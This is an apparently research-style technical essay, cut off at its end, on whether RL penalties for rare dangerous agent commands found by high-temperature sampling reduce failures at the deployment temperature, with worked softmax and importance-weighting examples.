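# Does Penalizing Failures Found at Raised Temperature Change How an Agent Behaves at Its Deployment Temperature?

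## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. Developers use this method to turn language models into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software and reading the results, and to train dangerous behaviour out of those agents. But the method directly corrects only behaviour that appears in the sampled outputs, and some dangerous actions are too rare to appear there. One remedy is to raise the temperature during training, a setting that makes unlikely outputs more frequent, and give a negative reward to the dangerous actions that then appear. The released agent still runs at its ordinary, lower temperature. No published experiment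 appears to have trained an agent this way and then reported its failure rate at that lower temperature, so whether the training makes it safer there is an open question.

An agent with shell access can run commands on an operating system. Suppose such an agent clears out old build files and deletes the wrong directory in about one of every million decisions. A training run with 100,000 of these decisions would contain 0.1 wrong deletions on average and have about a 90 percent chance of containing none. If users then had the agent make 20 million of these decisions a day, they would lose about 20 directories a day.

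An event of probability μ turns up about once in 1/μ ordinary runs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They count the deletion of a production database among the harms that a single unlucky run could do, and they note that if a billion people ran agents at once, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a related problem in which the input is rare, rather than the sampled output. Some unusual request makes the system misbehave, and billions of sampled requests might not include it. Raising the temperature can expose an agent that occasionally samples a bad command in an ordinary situation, but it does little to expose one that behaves badly every time on one strange request in a million, because it doesn't change which requests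 the agent receives.

### Policy, logits and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function known as softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the number that divides every logit before sampling. The policy is the resulting rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token in each situation. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole command or output.

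Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent chooses among three whole commands. Deleting the right directory has a logit of 0, asking the user for confirmation has −2, and deleting the wrong directory has −13.7. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 88 percent, 12 percent and about one in a million. At temperature 2, they are 73 percent, 27 percent and about one in 1,300. Raising the temperature is attractive because 100,000 training decisions would then contain about 77 wrong deletions, whereas at temperature 1 they would probably contain none.

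The deployment temperature is the temperature at which the released agent runs, and it is 1 in the examples unless otherwise noted. The raised-temperature policy is the same model, with the same logits in the same situation, sampled at a higher temperature. The tail is the large set of outputs to which a policy gives very low probability. Raising the temperature makes the whole tail more likely, not only the dangerous part. Even GPT-2 Small, an early and tiny language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are tens of thousands of unlikely continuations at each step, most of them presumably nonsense.

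### How a penalty moves the policy

A rollout is one complete run of the agent on a task, recorded for training. A penalty is a negative reward for a rollout or an action that someone, or some automatic check, has judged dangerous. The simplest algorithm that turns rewards into changes of the policy is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. It moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

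where $J$ is the average reward, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives to output $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward for that output, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward of other samples. The term $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make $y$ more likely. An output that beats the baseline pushes the parameters that way. An output that falls short of it pushes them the opposite way, and harder the further it falls short.

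The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything the policy might produce. Nobody can compute that average for a language model, so the algorithm averages over a sampled batch of rollouts instead. An output missing from the batch contributes no term. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that the probability of an unsampled bad output can still fall, but only indirectly. It may fall because other outputs gain probability and the total must stay at one, or because training pushes down similar outputs and the effect generalizes. As training makes bad outputs less likely, fewer of them are sampled and directly penalized.

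A larger penalty does not solve this. In the exact average, the wrong deletion counts in proportion to its probability times its penalty, so a penalty of −1 has a weight of about one millionth. A penalty a million times larger would offset the low probability in the average, but nearly every batch would still contain no wrong deletion, and the rare batch that did contain one would produce an enormous update.

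Sampling at a raised temperature means the rollouts come from a different distribution than the one being improved. Training is on-policy when the samples come from the policy the update is meant to improve, and off-policy when they come from another. Researchers call a distribution a proposal when they build it to find outputs that the target policy rarely produces. An importance weight corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each sample's contribution by $w(y) = p(y)/q(y)$, where $p$ is the target policy and $q$ is the policy that produced the sample. In the example, a wrong deletion found at temperature 2 has a weight of roughly 1/780, so the 77 deletions together count for about 0.1, which is what ordinary sampling would have given on average. The weighted signal therefore has the same average strength as before but varies less. For long outputs, the weight is a product of one ratio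 per token, and Yang and colleagues warn that small mismatches at each token can compound and make the weights vary enormously.

A KL penalty is a charge for moving the trained policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning began. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

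Zhao and colleagues subtract this quantity, divided by a constant β, from the reward, so a smaller β makes the penalty larger. Researchers usually add the penalty because training without it can exploit flaws in the reward model or collapse into degenerate text. The sum weights each output by its probability under the trained policy, so at temperature 1 the tail barely affects the penalty. Cutting the probability of the wrong deletion from one in a million to one in a billion adds about 0.000001 to the sum. Letting confirmation requests rise from 12 to 20 percent, in place of correct deletions, adds about 0.026, some 26,000 times as much. A KL penalty measured at the deployment temperature therefore does little to discourage removing a rare failure, but it does discourage side effects on common actions.

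### The temperatures at which agents run

Developers used to tune temperature freely, but several current models leave them little room to do so. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0 for the whole Gemini 3 family and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on hard reasoning. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that custom temperatures have no effect on that model. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists the temperature setting as deprecated for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the default model behind Google's managed agents, and instructs developers to remove it.

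Anthropic is stricter with its recent models. According to its *Migration guide*, a request to Claude Opus 5 that sets a non-default temperature returns an error, as it already did on Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list the same kind of error for Claude Haiku 5.5, while the older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts custom values. For the Claude models that accept the setting, AWS's *Request and Response*, part of the documentation for Amazon's model-hosting service, gives a default of 1 and a range from 0 to 1, so users could lower the temperature but not raise it above the default.

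The evidence for OpenAI's models is weaker because it comes from users of the company's developer forum. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who had tried a temperature of 0.1 on GPT-5 nano posted the resulting error message: "Only the default (1) value is supported." A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists OpenAI's reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling settings, with an exception for GPT-5.2 when its reasoning effort is "none". Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can choose any temperature, but 1 is a realistic value for many commercial agents.

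At temperature 0 the softmax formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the option with the highest logit every time, which is called greedy decoding. The agent in the example would then always delete the right directory. A greedy agent fails only in situations where the wrong command has the highest logit, so a penalty helps it only by changing which command has the highest logit.

Truncated sampling chooses tokens at random but excludes the least likely ones. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share p, and discards the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead; in its 2025 API reference, Anthropic described its purpose as removing "long tail" responses. Anthropic's *Release Notes* record a cut in the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 in 2025. With a cutoff like that, a single token with a probability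 of one in a million can never appear. Six successive tokens with a probability of one in ten each are also a one-in-a-million sequence, but every one of them can survive the cutoff. So under truncation, the rare failures left in deployment are those that build up from several mildly unlikely steps, and a failure caused by one very unlikely token at high temperature may not resemble them closely.

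### Two answers

One reason to expect the penalties to work is that the network computes one set of logits for each situation, and temperature only divides them. If training at temperature 2 lowers the logit of the wrong deletion relative to the other commands, the wrong deletion also becomes less likely at temperature 1 in that same situation. The effect could also generalize, so that a network penalized for many careless deletions, some of them in odd circumstances, becomes less prone to careless deletion overall. On this view, raising the temperature is just an efficient way to find examples, and it matters little that they come from a distribution the users never see.

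One reason to expect little effect, even though the logits are shared, is that hot sampling affects every token, not only the one that causes the failure. Over a long task the agent makes stray choices, which alter the files and text it sees next and lead it into situations that the deployed agent rarely enters. Its wrong deletions there may come from confusion that the sampling produced, in which case penalizing them would mostly teach the model how to behave when confused. The penalty also shifts probability to other actions and changes parameters that the model uses in ordinary situations, so its largest effects might be on actions nobody meant to change.

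The answer depends on how much the failures found by hot sampling overlap with those that occur in use, and on how far a correction in one situation carries over to another. The softmax formula gives the effect at deployment temperature for a fixed situation and a known change in the logits, but it doesn't determine which situations the rollouts will visit or which logits a given update will change.

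### What would count as a change

The penalty works if it lowers the failure's rate at the deployment temperature, on the tasks that users actually give the agent. For example, wrong deletions might fall from one in a million decisions to one in ten million. A drop in wrong deletions at temperature 2 is much easier to observe, but it does not establish that the penalty has worked, since the agent might have improved only in the strange situations that high-temperature sampling creates.

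The rates of harmless actions also need to be measured. In the three-command example, the agent could become safer by asking for confirmation before nearly everything, but this would often interrupt its users. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 warns that prompts that repeat instructions such as "ask first" can cause needless approval requests for safe actions. A rise in confirmation requests from 12 to 27 percent would affect about one decision in seven, whereas the failure it might prevent affects one in a million. The change could still be worthwhile if the lost directory is valuable enough, but judging that requires measuring both rates.

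Task performance matters for a similar reason. An agent that no longer deletes anything will never delete the wrong directory, but it also won't clear out build files.

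## How temperature ties the sampled policy to the deployed one

For a single decision, the policy at one temperature fixes the policy at every other. At temperature 1, option $i$ has probability $e^{z_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over all the options. Raising this to the power $1/T$ gives $e^{z_i/T}/Z^{1/T}$. The numerator is the one in the softmax formula at temperature $T$. The denominator is the same for every option, so it cancels when the results are rescaled to add up to one:

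$$p_T(i) = \frac{p_1(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_1(j)^{1/T}}$$

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) states the same rule in terms of the inverse temperature, $1/T$. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the options. As $T$ approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches one, and as $T$ grows, the options approach equal probability. The paper also shows that, of all the distributions with a given amount of randomness, the tempered one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. By that measure, raising the temperature makes a single decision more random while changing its distribution as little as possible.

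The odds of one option against another, meaning the ratio of their probabilities, follow an even simpler rule, because the denominator cancels:

$$\ln\frac{p_T(i)}{p_T(j)} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{T}$$

Suppose training cuts the odds of $i$ against $j$ by a factor of $k$ at temperature $T$. The log-odds at $T$ are the logit gap divided by $T$, so if they fall by $\ln k$, the gap falls by $T \ln k$. At temperature 1 the log-odds equal the gap, so the odds fall by a factor of $k^T$. At a deployment temperature $D$, they fall by a factor of $k^{T/D}$.

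Cutting a failure's probability by a given factor takes a larger logit change at a higher temperature, so the exponent is not a bonus for training at a high temperature. A tenfold cut takes a logit change of 4.6 at temperature 2 and 2.3 at temperature 1. A change that makes a failure ten times rarer in deployment makes it only about three times rarer in samples drawn at temperature 2. How far a given penalty moves the logits depends on the update rule.

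### A rare action at several temperatures

We can reuse the example of the agent that clears out build files, with slightly different logits. Action A deletes the right directory and has a logit of 0. Action B, a harmless alternative, asks the user for confirmation and has a logit of −3. Action C deletes the wrong directory and has a logit of −14. For now, we assume that each action is a single token and that the agent has no other options.

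| Temperature | A | B | C | Cut in C's odds against A at temperature 1, for each tenfold cut at this temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ (one in 1.3 million) | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ (one in 13,000) | 32-fold |
| 2 | 81.7% | 18.2% | 7.45 × 10⁻⁴ (one in 1,300) | 100-fold |
| 3 | 72.6% | 26.7% | 6.8 × 10⁻³ (one in 150) | 1,000-fold |

Suppose penalties at temperature 2 cut C's odds tenfold by lowering its logit from −14 to −18.6, while the logits of A and B stay the same. In 100,000 training decisions, wrong deletions fall from about 74 to about 7. At temperature 1, C's probability falls a hundredfold, from 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.9 × 10⁻⁹. That is an absolute drop of less than one in a million, which no ordinary test of the agent would detect. Over 20 million decisions a day, though, it reduces losses from 16 directories a day to about one every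 six days.

Under this rule, the odds between any two actions change in the same direction at every temperature. If C's odds against A fall at temperature 2, they also fall at temperature 1 in the same context. C's probability can rise at one temperature and fall at another, because it depends on both A and B, and temperature changes their relative weights. Suppose training raises B's logit from −3 to −1 and C's from −14 to −13.6. At temperature 2, C's probability falls by 7 percent because B's share grows so much. At temperature 1, it rises by 14 percent. The failure rate can therefore fall slightly at a high temperature while rising slightly at the deployment temperature, even in the same context.

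That reversal can't happen if C's logit falls relative to every alternative. Penalizing a sampled C has this effect when training adjusts the logits of one decision directly. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu et al., 2025) derives this update, which lowers the penalized action's logit and raises every other action's logit in proportion to that action's probability. A real network computes its logits from shared parameters, so an update can fail to lower C's logit relative to every alternative.

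Raising the temperature also changes the mix of failures found in training. At temperature 2, each action's odds relative to A become the square root of their value at temperature 1, so the odds of the rarest actions grow by the largest factor. C's odds grow about 1,100-fold, while those of a command with a logit of −28 grow about 1.2 million-fold. If the agent had 1,100 other dangerous commands, each with a logit of −28, they would together be sampled about as often as C at temperature 2, but about 1,100 times less often than C at temperature 1. About half the penalties would go to commands that cause less than a thousandth of the failures in deployment.

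A lower training temperature reduces this problem. At 1.5, the 1,100 commands would together appear only a tenth as often as C, but C itself would appear only once in about 13,000 decisions. The 1,100 commands are hypothetical, and how dangerous commands are actually spread over the tail is an empirical question. But unlikely tokens can add up. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) attributes the poor quality of text sampled from a model's unmodified distribution to a tail of unlikely tokens that are too common in aggregate.

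### Greedy decoding, low temperatures and top-p

The penalty in this example doesn't change how a greedy agent behaves, because a greedy agent deletes the wrong directory only when C has the highest logit. When C does rank first, a higher temperature makes the failure harder to find. If the logits were 0 for C, −1 for A and −3 for B, the probability of C would be 71 percent at temperature 1 and 55 percent at temperature 2. Ordinary sampling would expose that failure almost immediately, provided the training tasks included the context.

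Deployment temperatures between 0 and 1 have a milder version of the same effect. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that default temperatures cluster between 0.6 and 1.0. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, has a default of 0.6. At that temperature C's probability is 7 × 10⁻¹¹, so 20 million decisions a day would produce about one wrong deletion every two years. A change that cut C's odds tenfold at temperature 2 would cut them more than 2,000-fold at 0.6, but they would already be close to zero. Most of such an agent's failures would come from contexts in which the dangerous action is much closer in probability to the safe one.

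A top-p cutoff of 0.99 at temperature 1 already excludes C, so a penalty can't lower its rate in this context. The odds among the remaining actions still follow the temperature rule, because the final rescaling multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor.

Truncation matters during training too, and its effect depends on whether it comes before or after temperature is applied. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, report that HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang, three common programs for running models, apply temperature first. By default, llama.cpp truncates first, so any token that top-p excludes at temperature 1 stays excluded at every temperature, and raising the temperature can never reveal C. Top-k has the same limitation in either order, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens.

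When temperature is applied before top-p, top-p keeps more tokens as the temperature rises. Across ten models, Roush and colleagues found that the median number of tokens kept at each step by a cutoff of 0.9 grew from 2 at temperature 1 to about 90,000 at temperature 2. The three-action example has no such long tail of unlikely tokens. A and B still hold 99.9 percent of the probability at temperature 2, and a cutoff of 0.99 excludes C until the temperature reaches about 3.3. An agent deployed at temperature 1 with the same cutoff used in training cannot produce most of the added tokens in the same context. A trainer who penalizes failures that begin with one of these excluded tokens is correcting something that truncation already prevents.

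### Commands of more than one token

Real commands usually take several tokens, and the sampler applies the temperature to each token in turn. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call this myopic temperature scaling, as opposed to scaling the probabilities of complete outputs. The two procedures agree at temperature 1 but generally not at any other. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the reason in one line. For a sequence $x$, token-by-token sampling at temperature $T$ gives

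$$p_T^{\text{token}}(x) = \frac{p_1(x)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v p_1(v \mid x_{<t})^{1/T}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$ and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. Tempering whole sequences would divide by a single constant instead, the same for all of them. Each $Z_t$ depends on the text so far. At temperature 2 it equals 1 when the next token is certain, and 10 when there are 100 equally likely next tokens.

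For example, suppose the agent's first token is "list" with 99 percent probability or "delete" with 1 percent. The next token is certain after "list", but after "delete" the agent names one of 100 equally likely directories.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2, token by token | Temperature 2, whole sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 99% | 90.9% | 49.9% |
| Delete any directory | 1% | 9.1% | 50.1% |
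| Delete one particular directory | 0.01% | 0.091% | 0.50% |

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes the difference as an exponent of sums versus a sum of exponents. Token-by-token sampling adds up the probabilities of the 100 deletions to get 0.01, then takes the square root, which gives deleting a weight of 0.1. Whole-sequence tempering takes the square root of each deletion's probability to get 0.01 each, then adds these up, which gives deleting a weight of 1. "List" has a weight of about 0.995 under both methods.

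So if "temperature 2" meant tempering whole commands, deletions would be more than five times as common as they are with the samplers developers use. The gap can be much larger. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two distributions can have almost no overlap even for sequences of two tokens, although the proof is for lowered temperatures. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which raising the temperature over part of its range makes the complete outputs less varied.

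The wording of an action can therefore affect how often a sampler chooses it. Shih and colleagues describe a model that answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with a probability of 0.3 each, and something irrelevant with a probability of 0.1. Lowering the temperature favours the two answers that begin with "tap", because together they give that first token a probability of 0.6. A greedy sampler never answers "close door", though it is as likely as either of the others at temperature 1. A dangerous command might likewise become more or less likely when the temperature changes, because harmless commands share its first word.

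The $k^T$ rule still holds for the odds at each token, but not for a complete command when training changes several tokens. The command can even become less likely at one temperature and more likely at another. Suppose a wrong deletion consists of a "delete" token, with odds of 1 to 1,000 at temperature 1, followed by the name of the wrong directory, whose logit is 4 above that of its only alternative. If training raises the odds of "delete" at temperature 1 by 20 percent and reduces the logit gap from 4 to 2, the complete command becomes 9 percent less likely at temperature 2 but 8 percent more likely at temperature 1.

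*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of the numbers that language models choose, stores the logits from one pass through the model and uses them to recalculate each token's probability under 29 combinations of temperature and truncation, without running the model again. The study includes answers that span several tokens, so a trainer could use the same method on a dangerous command found at temperature 2 and compare its exact probability at temperature 1 before and after the penalty. This would show how the penalty changed the probability of one command in one recorded context. Estimating a failure rate over all commands and contexts is harder.

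### From the formula to a trained agent

The formula takes the change in the logits as given, so it can't show whether the training will work. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, found that their training became unstable when they sampled rollouts at temperatures of 1.2 and 1.5. Penalizing failures found at raised temperature could carry the same risk, but their result doesn't establish this because their method imitates good rollouts and doesn't penalize bad ones.

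Side effects scale with the same exponent as the intended effect. If training at temperature 2 happens to double the odds of B against A, those odds quadruple at temperature 1, and requests for confirmation rise from 4.7 percent to about 17 percent of decisions.

The formula also applies only within one identical context, and a high temperature can change the context quickly. Roush and colleagues ran a coding agent based on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B at temperature 2. With top-p, top-k or no truncation, the agent solved none of 100 programming tasks, because its commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. A hundredfold cut in C's odds after a page of garbled text does not imply any cut after a normal page, because the network computes different logits there.

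## What the penalty optimizes under three update rules

How far a penalty lowers the logit of a wrong deletion depends on how the training algorithm uses the samples it drew at temperature 2. The algorithm can compute each sampled output's probability at temperature 2 or temperature 1, and it can include or omit an importance weight. In the A/B/C example from the previous section, these choices change the strength of the penalty almost a thousandfold.

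### Three formulas for the same samples

Let $p_T$ be the raised-temperature policy, $p_1$ the policy at the deployment temperature of 1, and $r(y)$ the reward for output $y$. The matched rule computes log-probabilities at the temperature used for sampling:

$$g_{\text{matched}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\left[r(y)\,\nabla \log p_T(y)\right]$$

This is ordinary REINFORCE applied to the raised-temperature policy. It improves the average reward of an agent running at temperature 2, and any benefit at temperature 1 comes through the shared logits.

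The uncorrected rule draws the same samples but computes log-probabilities at temperature 1:

$$g_{\text{uncorrected}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\left[r(y)\,\nabla \log p_1(y)\right]$$

The weighted rule adds an importance weight to the uncorrected rule:

$$g_{\text{weighted}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\left[\frac{p_1(y)}{p_T(y)}\,r(y)\,\nabla \log p_1(y)\right]$$

In the average, $p_T(y)$ cancels and $p_1(y)$ takes its place, so the expected update is exactly that of ordinary training at temperature 1.

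Suppose the wrong deletion, C, earns a reward of −1 and the other two actions earn 0. The derivative of C's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $(1 - p_T(C))/T$, which is almost exactly 1 at temperature 1 and one half at temperature 2. Multiplying this derivative by the weight and the reward, and summing over a million samples, gives the total downward push on C's logit. The algorithm scales this push by the learning rate.

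| Rule | Wrong deletions in a million samples | Weight of each | Total push on C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training at temperature 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Matched, temperature 2 | 745 | 1 | 372 |
| Uncorrected, temperature 2 | 745 | 1 | 745 |
| Weighted, temperature 2 | 745 | 0.00106 | 0.8 |

Weighting makes the push no stronger on average than in ordinary training, but much less variable. In ordinary training at temperature 1, about 45 percent of million-sample batches contain no wrong deletion, and the standard deviation of the push is 0.9, which is larger than its average. With 745 weighted failures, the standard deviation is about 0.03. Ordinary training would need about 940 million samples to estimate the push as precisely.

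A trainer can strengthen the push by raising the penalty. With ordinary sampling, a penalty of −940 would produce rare, very large updates. With weighted samples from temperature 2, it produces 745 pushes of about 1 each, which is exactly what the uncorrected rule produces with a penalty of −1. So for C, the uncorrected rule amounts to ordinary training with a penalty 940 times as large.

The developer chooses that multiplier under the weighted rule, but under the uncorrected rule the temperature formula sets it, and rarer failures get larger multipliers. A dangerous command with a logit of −28 would have a multiplier of about a million, even if it did no more harm than C. The uncorrected rule also distorts rewards for safe actions. Any reward for B, the confirmation request, counts 3.8 times as much as in ordinary training, while a reward for A, the correct deletion, counts 0.86 times as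 much.

The matched rule has a different side effect, because a network can cancel a temperature of 2 by doubling all its logits. At temperature 2 it then behaves as it originally did at temperature 1, so wrong deletions fall from 745 to 0.8 per million samples. At temperature 1, the probability of a wrong deletion drops to about 7 × 10⁻¹³, but confirmation requests also drop, from 4.7 percent of decisions to 0.25 percent. Whether training would double the logits in this way is an empirical question. The incentive would be strongest if most hot rollouts failed because their text was garbled, because widening the gaps between logits would then recover much of the lost reward.

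### Why uncorrected penalties need a limit

The uncorrected rule also lacks a natural stopping point if the algorithm keeps reusing the same samples. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, analyse this problem for samples from any distribution $\mu$ that differs from the current policy $\pi$. With rewards of +1 and −1, the uncorrected update maximizes

$$\sum_{y \in \text{good}} \mu(y)\log \pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y \in \text{bad}} \mu(y)\log \pi(y)$$

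The first sum can't rise above zero, because a probability can't exceed 1. The second sum can grow without bound, because $-\log \pi(y)$ does so as $\pi(y)$ approaches zero. In the example, every tenfold cut in C's probability improves the objective by the same 0.0017, even when C is already too rare to matter. The update therefore keeps lowering C's logit, and in a real network the parameters it changes also affect other outputs.

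On-policy training avoids this because an output that becomes rare also disappears from the samples. Drawing fresh samples at temperature 2 protects less. When C becomes ten times rarer at temperature 1, it becomes only about 3.2 times rarer at temperature 2, so the uncorrected push falls from 745 to about 236. The weighted push falls from 0.8 to 0.08. The ratio of the uncorrected push to the weighted push therefore rises from 940 to about 3,000.

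With a baseline $c$ subtracted from the reward, Le Roux and colleagues show that the uncorrected update minimizes a loss with four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{constant} + R^{+}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{+}\|\pi) - R^{-}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{-}\|\pi) - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ is the sampling distribution restricted to rewarded outputs and weighted by their reward, and $R^{+}$ is their total reward. $\mu^{-}$ and $R^{-}$ are defined the same way for penalized outputs. The second term pulls the policy toward the rewarded samples, and the third pushes it away from the penalized ones. The last term moves the policy toward all samples if the baseline is negative and away from them if it is positive. In on-policy training, a baseline reduces noise without changing the expected update, but here it changes what the training optimizes.

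When the samples are drawn at temperature 2, any imitation is of the agent's behavior at that temperature. Suppose A and B earn +1, C earns −1, and the trainer subtracts no baseline. The uncorrected rule then pushes B's logit up by about 135,000 per million samples and C's down by only about 750. The deployed agent would drift toward asking for confirmation in 18 percent of decisions, as it does at temperature 2. Subtracting the average reward reduces the push on B to about 270 and increases the downward push on C to about 1,490. Whether the penalty or the imitation dominates therefore depends on the baseline, which on-policy trainers can treat as a matter of efficiency.

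Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, or TOPR, limits the penalties by giving rewarded outputs a weight of 1 and penalized outputs a weight of

$$w(y) = \min\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\right)$$

A penalized output's weight shrinks toward zero as the current policy becomes less likely to produce it. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper limit when this weight can reach zero, and that any fixed minimum above zero removes the limit if the samples include penalized outputs.

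TOPR would also undo most of what raising the temperature achieved. A wrong deletion sampled at temperature 2 has a ratio of 0.00106 before training, so TOPR would give it the same tiny weight as the weighted rule. Rewarded samples would keep their full weight, so the policy would still imitate the safe actions in the proportions sampled at temperature 2. TOPR protects a model from penalties on outputs it no longer produces, but it cannot distinguish those outputs from rare failures found by sampling at a raised temperature.

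Le Roux and colleagues tested the method on samples that became stale during training, not on samples drawn at a raised temperature. They had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions at temperature 1 to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, then trained it on this fixed set with rewards of +1 and −1. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its test answers were degenerate, while TOPR kept improving. Plain importance weighting performed as well as TOPR under the default settings, although its gradients grew as training went on. With 60 percent negative samples and a much looser cap on gradient size, plain importance weighting raised the share of bad solutions from 12 percent before training to 31 percent by the end.

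This evidence supports the theory, but the collapse may not occur with only a few penalties for rare failures. About a third of the samples in the default experiment were negative, whereas wrong deletions make up less than 0.1 percent of the samples at temperature 2 in the example. The two cases become much more similar if the trainer also penalizes failed tasks, because an agent sampled at a high temperature may fail most of them.

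*ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related instability in systems that generate rollouts and update the model in parallel. If the trainer uses only the current policy's log-probabilities, a stale negative sample that has since become very unlikely can dominate the loss. The paper's remedy is to divide each response's loss by its average negative log-probability per token. For C at temperature 1 that average is about 14, so the uncorrected push would fall from 745 to 53, still about 67 times the push under the weighted rule. This correction is much milder than TOPR's, and it doesn't require the trainer to know the response's probability under the sampling policy.

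### Clipping can cancel the penalty

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), two common algorithms for training language models, use the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older policy that generated it. They clip the update when this ratio moves too far from 1, so the gradient for a penalized token becomes zero once the ratio falls below a threshold, often 0.8.

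The effect of clipping on a rare failure depends on which temperature the software uses for each probability in the ratio. If it computes both at temperature 2, the ratio starts at 1 and the first update is as strong as under the matched rule. Clipping stops the push once C's probability at temperature 2 has fallen by 20 percent (about 36 percent at temperature 1), and the push resumes with the next batch of samples. If both probabilities use temperature 1, the first update follows the uncorrected rule. But if the current probability uses temperature 1 and the recorded one comes from sampling at temperature 2, the ratio starts at 0.00106, and clipping removes the direct push from all 745 wrong deletions.

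*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that clipping mattered more than importance weighting when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K with delays between generating samples and using them. Removing the importance weights from a clipped algorithm made almost no difference, while REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. A much wider clipping range sped up training without making it less stable, except when all the data came from the initial model. The mismatch between the sampling and trained policies came from different versions of one model, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of dropping weights as extreme as 0.00106.

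Yao and colleagues also show that an uncorrected update can converge to the wrong action. In their example, three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the sampling policy chooses them 30, 60 and 10 percent of the time, so the average reward is 0.58. The update weights each action's advantage over this average by its sampling rate, giving −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. The second action gains most because it is sampled most often, and the policy converges to it even though the third is better. Penalizing a wrong deletion likewise doesn't guarantee that training will favour the best safe alternative.

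### Weights multiply over a rollout

The weighted rule is precise in the three-action example only because the example has a single decision. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that the variance of a complete rollout's weight typically grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The A/B/C example shows how fast this can happen. For one decision, the weights are 1.17 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.00106 for C. Their average under hot sampling is 1, and their average square is

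$$\sum_i \frac{p_1(i)^2}{p_2(i)} \approx 1.123$$

For $H$ independent decisions of this kind, the average square is $1.123^H$, which is 3.2 for 10 decisions, 330 for 50 and about 109,000 for 100. Dividing the number of samples by this figure roughly gives the equivalent number of ordinary samples. A million hot rollouts of 100 decisions would estimate the agent's average reward about as well as nine ordinary rollouts.

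Implementations usually weight each token by its own ratio instead, as Yao and colleagues note. This avoids the long product but gives a biased estimate of the policy gradient. Theory still guarantees improvement if the two policies are close enough, but a policy at temperature 2 is often far from the same policy at temperature 1.

Cao and colleagues call an off-policy update consistent if it leaves the optimal policy unchanged on average. Their first proposition covers a broad class of updates that can include a weight for the whole rollout, a baseline and a KL penalty. Without a KL penalty, a consistent update must, at the optimum, weight rollouts in proportion to the full product of ratios, which the uncorrected rule doesn't do. With a KL penalty, an update can also be consistent without importance weights if it uses a particular baseline.

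### The target that a KL penalty sets

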